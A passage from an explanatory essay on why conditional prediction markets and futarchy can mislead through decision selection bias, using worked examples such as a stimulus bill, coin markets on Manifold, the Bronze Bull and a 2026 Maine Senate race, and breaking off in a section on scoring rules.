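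Officials have a private forecast that is right 90% of the time. They pass the bill if the forecast predicts a recession, and otherwise they reject it because they worry about debt. So they pass the bill 90% of the time before a recession and 10% of the time otherwise. Traders know how the officials behave but haven't seen the forecast.

If the bill passes, traders can infer a 90% chance of recession, so they expect unemployment of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6%. If it fails, they infer a 10% chance and expect 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4%. The stimulus therefore appears to raise unemployment by 2.2 points, although it would lower unemployment by one point with or without a recession.

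Expected unemployment for each combination of forecast and decision shows what has gone wrong:

| Officials' private forecast | With the stimulus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of a recession | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Gives no warning | 4.4% | 5.4% |

The stimulus lowers the figure by one percentage point in both rows. But officials pass the bill only after a warning and reject it only when there is none, so the market forecasts 7.6% if the bill passes and 5.4% if it is rejected. The other two combinations never occur, so bets on those figures never pay out.

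The traders have made no mistake, because anyone who offered to bet at the causal figures of 6% and 7% would lose money on average, whichever way the decision went. An AI forecaster scored only on the forecast whose condition came true would also do best by answering 7.6% and 5.4%.

### Where the gap comes from

In the stimulus example, the coming recession is a common cause, raising unemployment and making officials more likely to pass the bill. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a similar case in which the decision has no effect.

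Voters in the post want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The example has seven equally likely states of the world. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them and attacks in two of those four, whoever is president. The causal probability of an attack is therefore 2/7 for either candidate. But Clinton wins in three of the seven states and Bush in four, with one attack in each group. The conditional probabilities of an attack are 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, so market prices would show a lower risk under Bush even if every trader knew that the choice made no difference.

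One commenter objected that if Kim's fate were known before the election, traders could take it into account and the gap would disappear. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when the news comes after people trade but before the decision.

Reverse causation can also make a conditional price differ from a policy's effect. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a market on whether carbon emissions will rise over ten years if a climate treaty becomes law. Rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding the treaty. Emissions would then be higher in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it, even if the treaty did nothing.

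A decision can also reveal something about the people who made it. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, cites a play-money market from 2022 that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, with an implied chance of 5.4% if it did not. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would bring NATO and Russian aircraft into combat. They may also have thought that leaders willing to declare one would also be willing to send tanks. That would make aggressive leadership a common cause of the declaration and the launch.

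Measuring the outcome after the decision rules out reverse causation, but not other reasons why the two might be correlated. For example, traders could bet on a company's share price in two years, conditional on the board dismissing the chief executive within the next month. A later fall in the share price can't cause the dismissal. But suppose there are rumours that the company's new owner hates the chief executive and would wreck the company out of spite. A dismissal would tend to confirm the rumours, so the conditional price would be low even if the chief executive was terrible.

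Another approach is to control for the common cause, as statisticians do with survey data. The government could run four markets on unemployment, one for each combination of stimulus or no stimulus and recession or no recession. The forecasts would be 8% with stimulus and 9% without it if there is a recession, and 4% and 5% if there isn't. Weighting these by the overall chance of recession, which is 50% here, gives the correct figures of 6% with stimulus and 7% without it.

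This works only if the government can list the common causes and define them well. Dynomight points out that the markets must control for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, but for nothing that the decision influences. A recession may be something the decision influences, since a large stimulus could prevent one. Each yes-or-no cause also doubles the number of markets, so three causes and two options require sixteen, and the exchange would refund most of the bets. Anders_H considers the approach impractical for these reasons, and because experts may change their minds about which causes matter while the market is running.

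### Hanson's dismissed chief executive

Hanson identified this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, long before these critics. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) traces his discussion of it to a talk in October 1999. In his 2002 slides on conditional markets, he connected it with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in the philosophy of choice.

Hanson's blog post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates this with a diagram. One axis shows what a company's shares would be worth if the board dismissed the chief executive, and the other shows their worth if it didn't. Traders know only that the true point lies somewhere inside an oval, while the board knows exactly where it is and chooses accordingly. At the centre of the oval, the shares are worth more if the board dismisses the chief executive, but the price conditional on dismissal is lower than the price conditional on keeping the chief executive.

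A simpler version with two possible cases has the same result:

| | Probability | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak company | 2/3 | $50 | $40 |
| Strong company | 1/3 | $80 | $85 |
| Average | | $60 | $55 |

Given only what traders know, dismissing the chief executive is better by $5. But the board knows whether its company is weak or strong, and it dismisses the chief executive only if the company is weak. Traders therefore price the shares at $50 if the board dismisses the chief executive and $85 if it doesn't. The board chooses correctly in both cases, but the prices could mislead anyone who takes them as advice, such as shareholders pressing the board or a later board that knows less.

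### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Philosophers have long argued over which of the two quantities a rational person should use. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both.

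Evidential decision theory recommends the option with the best expected outcome given that one chooses it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the closed box can expect $990,000, while those who take both can expect $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The closed box already contains the $1 million or it doesn't, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

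The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the difference through the states of the world that a decision-maker considers. Evidential theory requires these states to be probabilistically independent of the available acts, while causal theory requires them to be causally independent. A coming recession is causally independent of the stimulus bill but not probabilistically independent of it.

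Evidential reasoners tend to end up much richer in Newcomb's problem. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) argues that this doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalize to other problems. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) agrees with Lewis but argues that Newcomb's problem is the wrong case to prove it, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box.

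The stimulus example more closely resembles the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss alongside Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory*. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Deciding not to smoke would suggest that a person is healthier, but it wouldn't improve their health. Similarly, rejecting the stimulus would suggest that the economy is stronger, but unemployment would be a point higher than necessary.

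Anders_H concluded that governing by conditional markets means following evidential decision theory. According to another LessWrong post, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld reached the same conclusion about futarchy in 2017, using an example based on Newcomb's problem. In *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018), Oesterheld shows that a decision-maker who repeats whatever has worked well also ends up following evidential decision theory. A ministry that compared past years this way would find that unemployment averaged 7.6% with a stimulus and 5.4% without, and might never pass a stimulus again.

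When Dynomight renewed the criticism in 2025, Hanson replied that he took no position on which kind of conditional a decision-maker should use, but that the bets and the decision should use the same one. He thought prices would settle on whichever kind wins bettors the most money, and that decision-makers should want that kind too.

He is right about what the prices will settle on. But in the stimulus example, the conditional that makes traders money gives 7.6% and 5.4%, and officials shouldn't act on that comparison under either theory. An official who has seen the recession forecast compares 7.6% with 8.6% and passes the bill. An evidential theorist in the same office would do so too, because once the official knows the forecast, the decision is no further evidence about the economy. The market's comparison is misleading because traders lack the officials' forecast, so using the same conditional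 helps only if traders and officials also have the same information.

### The Maine Senate race

The scandal that hit Graham Platner in July 2026, after he had become the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Maine, shows how hard it is to infer an effect from market prices. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, uses two equations to estimate how much Platner hurt the party.

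Let *d* be the party's chance of winning if Platner dropped out, and *k* its chance if he stayed. Weighting *d* and *k* by the market's chances of his leaving and staying gives the party's overall chance:

before: 0.09*d* + 0.91*k* = 0.54

after: 0.96*d* + 0.04*k* = 0.63.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.87(*d* − *k*) = 0.09, so *d* is about 10 points higher than *k*. The party had roughly a 63% chance without Platner and a 53% chance with him.

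The subtraction works only if the scandal left *d* and *k* unchanged, which seems doubtful. *Platner's Scandal Upends Maine Senate Race* (Evans, 2026) reports that major endorsers abandoned Platner and that a senior Democrat said the party's Senate campaign committee would not invest in the race if he stayed. Both would reduce *k*. If *k* fell to 30%, the same prices would imply that replacing him was now worth 34 points. If the scandal had instead lowered the party's chance of winning by 5 points even with a new candidate, replacing him beforehand would have been worth nearly 16 points.

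An earlier episode shows that bad news could hurt the party without making Platner's withdrawal likely. Hoey (2026), writing for the exchange Kalshi, says the party's odds fell to 52% in early June after newspaper reports about Platner's private life. Traders put the chance of his dropping out at only 11%.

The result also depends on when one reads the prices. Evans found that on 7 July the party's chance of winning was 56% or 57%, up from 54% at the start, while the chance of Platner leaving before 9 July was over 70%, compared with a starting exit price of 9%. These changes imply that Platner staying in the race would lower the party's chance by no more than about 5 points. The comparison is rough because the 70% figure covers only exits before 9 July, but traders must have thought an exit at any time at least as likely, and a higher exit probability would only lower the estimate.

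Platner formally withdrew on 10 July (ABC News, *Graham Platner officially withdraws from Maine Senate race*, 2026). His replacement, Troy Jackson, won the seat in November (Stanton, *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*, 2026). Jackson's victory doesn't show how much Platner was hurting the party's chances, because we can't observe how Platner would have done if he had stayed in the race.

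Conditional markets would have shown *d* and *k* without any subtraction, but they might still have misled the party. Traders in June could reasonably have expected Platner to leave only if something damaging came out. The price for "if he drops out" would then mostly reflect cases where a scandal had already hurt the party, while the price for "if he stays" would mostly reflect cases with no scandal. The gap between the two prices would have understated how much the party would gain by replacing him when no scandal had broken.

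### Hanson's remedies for advisory markets

Hanson accepts that prices can mislead when new information arrives after they form but before the decision is made. He thinks governments can usually avoid this. They can publish the decision-makers' information or, where the law allows, let people with access to it trade. They can also announce when they will decide and use the prices from just before then, so that traders needn't worry about what officials might learn later. If officials don't know when they will want to act, they can run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. He also suggests making some decisions at random.

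Announcing the date addresses information that has yet to arrive, but not what officials already know. In the stimulus example, officials had their private forecast from the start, so the first remedy is needed.

Letting insiders trade does not help there. Suppose an official who has seen the warning opens a trading account. The price of unemployment with the stimulus is already 7.6%, which is correct given the warning. The price without the stimulus is 5.4% and should be 8.6%, but the official knows that the bill will pass and that the exchange will refund any bet on that market, so he can't make money by correcting the price.

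An insider could profit if the decision also depended on something unrelated to the economy, such as a close vote in parliament. The bill might then fail despite the warning, and bets at 5.4% would make a large profit. Publishing the forecast is more reliable, since traders could revise both prices without waiting for an insider to find trading worthwhile. But governments may have good reasons to keep some information secret, particularly about banks or wars.

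Sharing part of the information may not be enough either. Suppose public data make traders 90% sure that a recession is coming, while officials still follow their own forecast. Traders would price unemployment at about 8% with the stimulus and 7% without it, so the stimulus would still look harmful. They would have to be more than 96% sure of a recession before the prices ranked the options correctly.

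### Is serious bias rare?

Hanson says that the chief executive diagram is a deliberately bad case and that the problem is "rare overall". His evidence is a set of further diagrams with different correlations between the two share prices, and in most of them the ranking doesn't reverse. These diagrams show that a reversal requires a particular pattern, but they don't show how often real decisions fit it.

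The diagram also assumes that the board always does what is best for the share price. If the officials in the stimulus example similarly cared only about unemployment, they would pass the bill every time, and there would be no bias. But they also care about debt, which the market doesn't measure, so they sometimes reject the bill. Governments usually have several aims, so diagrams that make the same assumption would leave out a common source of bias.

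The size of the bias depends on how much the decision reveals and how much that information matters. In the stimulus example, a recession adds 4 points to unemployment and the bill removes only one. The officials' forecast doesn't need to be very good to reverse the ranking:

| How often the officials' forecast is right | Price with the stimulus | Price without it | Apparent effect on unemployment |
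|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 1.0 point lower |
| 60% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.2 points lower |
| 75% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 point higher |
| 90% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.2 points higher |

The bill starts to look harmful once the forecast is right more than 62.5% of the time. If the forecast were right 75% of the time, a bill that cut unemployment by 3 points would appear to cut it by only one point.

Hanson's claim therefore seems most plausible for decisions with large effects, or ones where officials know little that traders don't. A change to the rules for licensing hairdressers, for example, probably reveals almost nothing about the economy. But its effect on national welfare would also be tiny, so even a slight signal about the economy could move prices more than the effect does. Most individual laws have small effects on a measure as broad as GDP, so futarchy's national welfare markets are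 a particularly hard case for his claim.

Other writers expect the problem to be common. Gwern, in *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, argues that people systematically underestimate how often two things share a cause, and are then surprised by the results of randomized experiments. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that the bias is worst when each trader knows little about the state of the economy, because traders then learn the most from the decision. A government also has the most to gain from pooling traders' knowledge under those conditions. The post also argues that giving the market control of the decision wouldn't help.

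One piece of evidence comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s ran internal markets on whether customers would like a proposed car feature, conditional on the company testing it in market research. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that features trading at low and intermediate prices did much worse than their prices implied. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test an odd idea, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, only if managers knew something in its favour. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers, and it may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero, which would also fit the prices.

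Hanson himself says that theory can only partly answer the question. He hopes to run laboratory experiments to find reliable ways to make decisions based on conditional prices.

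## Whether letting the market decide removes the bias

In the stimulus example, the prices were misleading because officials based their choice on a forecast that traders hadn't seen. Futarchy takes the choice away from those officials by passing a bill whenever its price is higher, so a private forecast can't affect the decision unless someone trades on it first. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that the market should decide directly because conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices lack.

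Some defenders claim more than Hanson, whose claim covers only decisions that the prices determine. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* describes conditional probabilities as "exactly what a decision maker needs" in a case where a candidate and his party would have made the decision.

Let *q* stand for the closing prices, and let *A* be the option that the decision rule selects at those prices. Then

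E[*W* | *A*, *q*] = E[*W* | do(*A*), *q*].

Anyone who knows the closing prices and the rule already knows what the government will choose, so they learn nothing more about the economy from the choice. In the stimulus example, traders who don't have the officials' forecast would put the chance of recession at 50%. They would expect unemployment of 6% with the bill and 7% without it, so the government, following the rule, would correctly pass the bill.

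A commenter on the 2015 post about Clinton and Bush made the same point with a causal diagram. If prices pick the president, the only arrow into the election comes from the market. The commenter thought this worked but wanted someone with more expertise to check it.

One difficulty is that people trade for weeks before the close, when nobody yet knows the closing prices. Another is that the rule selects only one option at any given set of prices, so nothing in the equation keeps the other option's price accurate.

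### Dynomight's two coins

Dynomight's argument against the defence begins with a bent coin. Suppose its chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents, since the average chance is 40%. Now suppose the seller will scan the coin after the sale and refund the buyer unless the scan shows that heads is more likely than tails. The contract is now worth 60 cents, because the buyer gets a refund if the chance of heads is 20%.

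A market that decides whether to flip the coin works like a less accurate scanner. Other traders may learn something about the coin, and the final price is more likely to be high if the coin is good. An early bidder should therefore offer more than 40 cents, even though 40% is an honest estimate.

This does harm mainly when it raises some options' prices more than others, which Dynomight's second example shows can happen. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After a week of trading, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

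A trader who pays 90 cents for a contract on B can gain but not lose, as long as the truth about B comes out in time. If other traders find out that B always lands heads, they will bid its price up, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will gain 10 cents. If they find out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it, and the trader will get the 90 cents back. Nobody has a similar reason to pay more than 60 cents for A, because traders have nothing more to learn about it. B's price therefore rises above A's, although B is less likely to land heads.

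Several readers objected. One pointed out that the chance of somebody learning more has to be large enough to make up for B's one-point disadvantage. A small chance is enough. If traders expect the organiser to flip B unless somebody discovers that it always lands tails, a 5% chance of discovery raises B's price to just over 60 cents.

Another reader asked who would push B's price past A's. Suppose a trader who believes a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads accidentally bids its price up to 51 cents, five minutes before the close. Because their own bid raised the price, they should sell rather than conclude that somebody must have scanned the coin. Overpaying for B is safe only for traders whose own bids won't cause the organiser to flip it.

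A third reader argued that when most traders do their own research, the rest can rely on them and safely overpay for B, but when too few do, relying on them becomes risky and research becomes worthwhile again. Dynomight accepted that a trader who knew they were making the last bid would bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second.

So the critics and defenders disagree less than they appear to. Early prices can rank the coins wrongly even if every trader is rational, but when a government lets the market decide, only the closing prices need to rank them correctly.

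### The theorem about payouts

Dynomight also asked whether a different payment formula could make traders bid what they believe. Suppose a trader pays *x*, the final market price is *y*, and the outcome *z* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The exchange pays the trader *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), which can be any formula that refunds *x* whenever *y* is below some threshold *c*. Dynomight proved that no such formula will always lead traders to bid their true estimate of *z*.

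The proof compares two beliefs that differ only about cases in which the exchange gives refunds. Suppose the threshold is 50 cents, and two traders both think the final price is equally likely to be above or below it.

| | Chance of heads if the price ends above 50 cents | Chance of heads if it ends below | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Second trader | 80% | 40% | 60% |

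The traders disagree about the coin, but the disagreement can't affect what either earns. Whatever the formula, any bid has the same expected return for both, so they have reason to bid the same amount, and that amount can't reveal both traders' estimates, 50% and 60%.

The proof requires that a refund be possible, and that the traders agree on every combination of price and outcome above the threshold. An earlier version required only that they agree on the average outcome there. Dynomight corrected the proof after a reader noticed that this wasn't enough, because the formula might reward outcomes unevenly. The proof also assumes that the trader can't influence the final price.

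The theorem shows that a refundable bet can't reveal what a trader believes about cases where the refund applies. But a government only needs the better option to have the higher price, and two prices can both be wrong and still be in the right order. One reader argued that futarchy therefore still works, since each market covers the cases in which the other gives refunds. Dynomight replied that the proof could be extended to a threshold that varies, and asked for an argument that the better option always wins, a claim the theorem neither proves nor disproves.

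### The experiment on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money exchange Manifold, turned the coin example into a real market. Hanson reproduces the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Traders knew the odds for both coins and that, 24 hours before the close, they would learn which kind of coin B was. The organiser would then flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the market on the other.

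Before the reveal, traders bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the exchange's newsletter. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it stayed large. After the reveal, the prices came into line with the coins' true chances, as Dynomight acknowledged, so the closing prices pointed to the right coin.

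Dynomight concluded from the early prices that futarchy doesn't work in general, and that its defenders must state exactly which further assumptions would make it work. The newsletter article accepts that the market was badly distorted but considers it an artificial case. It compares the problem to gerrymandering, which is a serious fault in some elections but hardly a reason to abandon representative government.

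The article argues that the distortion needs three unusual conditions. Traders must know the exact odds, news about one option must come out before the market settles, and the market's own prices must determine which bets count. The first condition doesn't seem necessary, because B's price would also rise if traders had only a rough idea of its chances. The second is common in government, where new economic figures come out every month, and the third is what futarchy proposes.

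The newsletter reports a second trial, in which Manifold's traders played a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles locked in a move before each round, and the traders' move was whichever option had the highest price. Tumbles could bet too, except in the last 12 hours. The traders won 4–3. The newsletter doesn't present this as a meaningful test, and a player choosing moves at random would win such a match about half the time.

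### Hanson's reply about timing

Hanson agrees that the coin prices were badly biased and that taking them at face value would be a mistake. He blames the bias on information that came out after the prices were set but before the decision was made, a problem he had already warned about.

He works through the Manifold market with a decision tree, allowing a small probability *α* that the organiser flips the wrong coin after the reveal. B's opening price should equal the chance that it always lands heads, given that the organiser flips it:

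0.59(1 − *α*) / [0.59(1 − *α*) + 0.41*α*].

B is worth the full $1 if there is no chance of a mistake, and 96 cents if there is a 5% chance. The 90% price on Manifold would make sense if traders put the chance of a mistake at about 14%, although people trading with play money may have had other reasons to leave the price there.

Dynomight proposed a harder version in which the bias would last until the market closed. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes immediately and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, the organiser reveals which kind of coin B is. Otherwise, trading continues.

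The market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal. Traders should therefore price B at about 74 cents before the reveal, compared with 60 cents for A. If the market then closes without a reveal, the organiser flips B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the organiser would still flip B if it had just a 45% chance of always landing heads, because its price would be about 62 cents, still above A's.

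In this version the decision depends only on market prices, and it is still wrong. Removing the bias also requires that traders know when the decision will be made.

Hanson's remedy is to open a new market before each possible decision. Here, traders would bet on three options: flip A now, flip B now, or wait. Bets on "flip B now" would count only if the organiser flipped B before learning anything more about it, so they would be worth 59 cents, while bets on "flip A now" would be worth 60 cents.

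Waiting would be worth more than flipping either coin now. If the reveal comes before the random deadline, the organiser can flip B if B always lands heads and A otherwise, which gives an 84% chance of heads. If the deadline comes first, the organiser has to flip A. Waiting is therefore worth about 72 cents on average, so market prices would correctly favour it.

### Whether a government can keep to this order

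A central bank could come fairly close. It already sets interest rates on announced dates, and leaving rates alone is a natural way to wait. Legislation is harder, partly because Hanson's own rule for adopting proposals compares prices averaged over two consecutive weeks. If new employment figures come out in the second week, they arrive after the first week's prices but before the decision, which is the order he warns against.

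He has since advised shortening that period and paying traders more for information just before it begins. That would reduce the bias, but anyone who wanted to distort the price would have a shorter period to concentrate on.

Adding "wait" creates another problem. Suppose a bill would raise the welfare measure by 0.02 over ten years, and traders expect that if it doesn't pass this week, it will pass next week. Waiting then loses only one week of the benefit, or about 0.00004. Hanson's rule requires a gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, and few markets have a spread narrow enough for a difference that small to qualify. A good bill might keep losing to "wait" until traders stopped expecting it to pass.

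The legislature could avoid this by treating rejection as final for, say, a year. Traders would then compare passing the bill with going without it for long enough to matter. But the government would lose the chance to respond to news during that year, and "wait" was added to preserve that chance.

Emergencies are harder still. A government facing a bank run might have to decide over a weekend, while officials learn more every hour. Traders could hardly price a new set of options before each possible decision.

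The order of events is easier to arrange if the market only has a veto. Suppose the market opens after the legislature votes. In the stimulus example, traders infer from the vote to pass the bill that officials have seen a warning, so they put the chance of recession at 90% whether or not the market blocks the bill. They expect unemployment of 7.6% if the bill takes effect and 8.6% if it doesn't. An official who had seen the warning would use the same figures, so the market doesn't block the bill. If the market had opened before the vote, the bias would have returned.

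### Betting on the price at the close

In January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested another way to deal with news that arrives before a decision, in *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets. Hanson later added a link to it in *Decision Selection Bias*.

Alexander's example is about how an American election will affect GDP. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election. An oil strike would help the economy under either party and make voters more likely to choose the Republicans.

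| | Chance | GDP growth under Democrats | GDP growth under Republicans | Chance of a Republican win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |

Growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrats whether or not someone has struck oil. But a Republican win suggests that someone has, so ordinary conditional markets would forecast growth of about 3.9% under the Republicans and 5.3% under the Democrats, which is a Democratic lead of only 1.4 points. If the Democrats' true advantage were less than about 1.6 points, the markets would forecast higher growth under the Republicans.

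Alexander would add a second pair of markets, in which people bet today on what the two conditional prices will be on the day before the election. By then, everyone will know whether there is oil. The prices will be 10% for the Democrats and 7% for the Republicans if there is, and 5% and 2% if there isn't. Weighting these by the chance of oil gives 6.25% and 3.25%, and the difference of 3 points is correct.

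The method works because the second pair of markets never refunds bets. A bet on the Democrats' eve-of-election price pays out no matter which party wins, so the trader has no reason to think about what a Democratic win would reveal.

Alexander admits that it doesn't work if something important remains hidden until after the election. For example, voters might each know that their own finances had improved, and vote Republican for that reason before any statistic showed the improvement. The same problem arises in the stimulus example if the officials keep their forecast secret. The conditional prices will still be 7.6% and 5.4% just before the decision, and people betting on those prices will forecast the same misleading figures.

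One reader asked why the second pair of markets was needed, since voters could look at the first pair the day before the election. That objection applies strongly to futarchy, which already uses prices from just before the decision. Alexander's method would be more useful to a party choosing its platform a year ahead, or a ministry deciding which bills to draft.

### The Bronze Bull and the bailout

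The coin examples rely on news from outside the market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can produce the bias by themselves, even when the market fully controls the decision.

In the post's main example, someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would slightly reduce national welfare. But traders think the market would approve such an extravagance only if the economy were strong, so they expect welfare to be high if the market approves it.

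The post gives a formula for the effect. Suppose welfare will be 1.0 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, each equally likely, and the bull would cost 0.05 in either case. The market has a 70% chance of approving it in good times and a 30% chance in bad times. Approval then implies a 70% chance of good times, and rejection implies a 30% chance. The prices are

if adopted: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.80

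if rejected: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The bull wins by 0.15, although its only effect is harmful. Approval is evidence of good times, which adds 0.20 to the difference, while the bull's real effect subtracts only 0.05. If the market approved the bull with probability p in good times and 1 − p in bad times, and the other numbers stayed the same, the bull would win whenever p was above 55%.

A trader who bet at the causal figures, here 0.70 with the bull and 0.75 without it, would lose money, as in the stimulus example.

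The post's other example, a bailout, is the reverse case and closely resembles the stimulus bill. In this example, the bailout would raise welfare by 0.05, and the market has a 30% chance of approving it in good times and a 70% chance in bad times. The market then prices welfare at 0.70 if the bailout is adopted and 0.85 if it is rejected, so it rejects the bailout. A commenter on LessWrong recalled the same problem with forecasts of deaths conditional on lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

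The post calls these shared beliefs about what approval means "superstitions" and argues that they would last because they are useful to traders. Someone who learns that hard times are coming would normally have to bet on low welfare in both markets, knowing that one of the bets will be refunded. If everyone associates rejection with hard times, the trader can put all the money into the "rejected" market. This explains why traders might tolerate a superstition, but the advantage would be small if they could also bet on national welfare in a market with no condition attached.

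The post makes an exception for cryptocurrency projects. A token's value depends largely on confidence, so a bull that signals confidence might raise that value.

### What approval can reveal at the close

The Bronze Bull model assumes that the market approves the bull 70% of the time in good times and 30% in bad times. But the prices it produces, 0.80 and 0.65, would lead the market to approve the bull every time. The market could approve it more often in good times only if the closing prices differed between good times and bad. Traders could then tell from the prices whether times were good, which is the information that approval was supposed to reveal.

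One way to make the model consistent is to assume that traders receive news about the economy before the market closes. The news is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and it is accurate 70% of the time.

| News before the close | Chance of good times | Welfare with the bull | Welfare without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 70% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Unfavourable | 30% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

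If traders expect the market to approve the bull after favourable news and reject it after unfavourable news, the early prices, set before the news, will be 0.80 and 0.65, as in the post. But at the close, traders know whether the news was favourable, and the bull is worse by 0.05 in either case.

This holds even if the prices don't reflect everything that anyone knows. Some traders may hide what they know or lack the money to act on it, but what they hold back can't affect a decision that depends only on the prices. It could make the forecasts less accurate, but it wouldn't make approval a sign of good times to someone who can already see the closing prices.

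The chosen option's price is therefore sound when the market closes. Suppose the news is unfavourable, but traders still price welfare with the bull at 0.80. The market is about to approve the bull, so bets on that price will count. Anyone who knows that welfare with the bull will average only 0.60 can sell at 0.80 and expect a profit. The selling will continue until the price falls to 0.60 or the bull is no longer winning.

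### The price of the rejected option

The rejected option's price is much less reliable. Suppose the news is favourable and welfare with the bull is correctly priced at 0.80. Welfare without it should be priced at 0.85, but traders have left it at 0.65. The bull will win, so the exchange will refund every bet on welfare without it. Nobody loses money from the mispricing, and a trader who buys a few contracts at 0.65 only gets a refund.

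The Bronze Bull argument still holds in this form. The market can approve a harmful policy if traders undervalue the alternative, and approval keeps that error from being discovered. For example, if traders approve the bull because they believe that rejecting it would be a sign of hard times, they never see what would have happened without it.

A trader with enough money could still correct the price by buying "welfare if rejected" contracts until they rose from 0.65 to just above 0.80. The market would then reject the bull, and the trader would own contracts worth 0.85. If other traders pushed the price back down, the exchange would refund the purchases. Those other traders would be taking the larger risk, because if they failed, they would have sold contracts for less than they were worth.

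A reader of Hanson's blog noticed that an undervalued option can also attract buyers who know that it is worse. Suppose one option is worth 0.60 but trades at 0.30, and another is correctly priced at 0.70. A trader who bought the first until its price was just over 0.70 might pay about 0.50 per contract on average, and so would profit if the market then chose it. Other traders could prevent this with little risk by selling at 0.70, since they would either gain 0.10 per contract or get a refund, but only if they were paying attention.

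Traders may not correct the price of an option that will probably lose, because the expected return is small. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 would normally expect to earn 20%. If the option has only a 5% chance of winning, and the trade is refunded otherwise, the expected return is 1%, which a savings account paying 4% a year would match in three months. Welfare contracts might run for decades, although the exchange could give refunds as soon as the market had made its decision. Hanson's 2002 slides list thin markets and decision selection bias as separate problems, but here a thin market could let the bias persist.

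Readers of Alexander's column discussed a similar case. If the Republicans have a 99% chance of winning on the day before an election, hardly anyone will bother to correct the price of a contract that depends on a Democratic win, so that price becomes cheap to distort. Another reader replied that the price hardly matters if the Democrats are almost certain to lose. That is a fair answer when voters decide the election for other reasons, but under futarchy the prices determine which option is chosen, so an option may be almost certain to lose only because its price is too low.

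The problem would be smaller if the government occasionally chose the option with the lower price, because bets on that option would then sometimes count. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, argues that real decision-makers already do this, and gives President Trump's tariffs as an example. Traders expected the government to respond to a fall in share prices, so prices fell by perhaps a tenth of what they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to stay. Prices still fell, because the government might not have responded.

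Occasional departures from the rule help only if they are unrelated to the outcome. A government that overrode the market whenever officials had private evidence of a recession would bring back the original stimulus problem, because traders would again treat the decision as news about the economy. A lottery wouldn't have this effect, so both Hanson and Dynomight have suggested making some decisions at random.

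## Random decisions and payments that reward honest forecasts

If a government sometimes chose by lottery, the market price of every option would have some chance of being tested against an actual outcome. But a forecaster who can influence the choice may still earn more by lying, unless the government also changes how it pays for forecasts.

### A lie that costs nothing

Suppose a government will pass whichever of two stimulus bills, a tax cut (A) or a road-building program (B), has the higher forecast chance of bringing unemployment below 5%. Market prices imply a 79% chance if A passes and 30% if B passes. One trader knows that the true chances are 80% for A and 75% for B. A is the better bill, but other traders have badly underrated B.

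Under the Brier version of the market scoring rule, a trader who moves a forecast from *r* to the true probability *q* expects to gain (*q* − *r*)². If the trader corrects both prices, the government will pass A, so the trader expects to gain (0.80 − 0.79)² = 0.0001 from correcting A's price. The trader gains nothing from the much larger correction to B's price, because the exchange cancels bets on a bill that doesn't pass.

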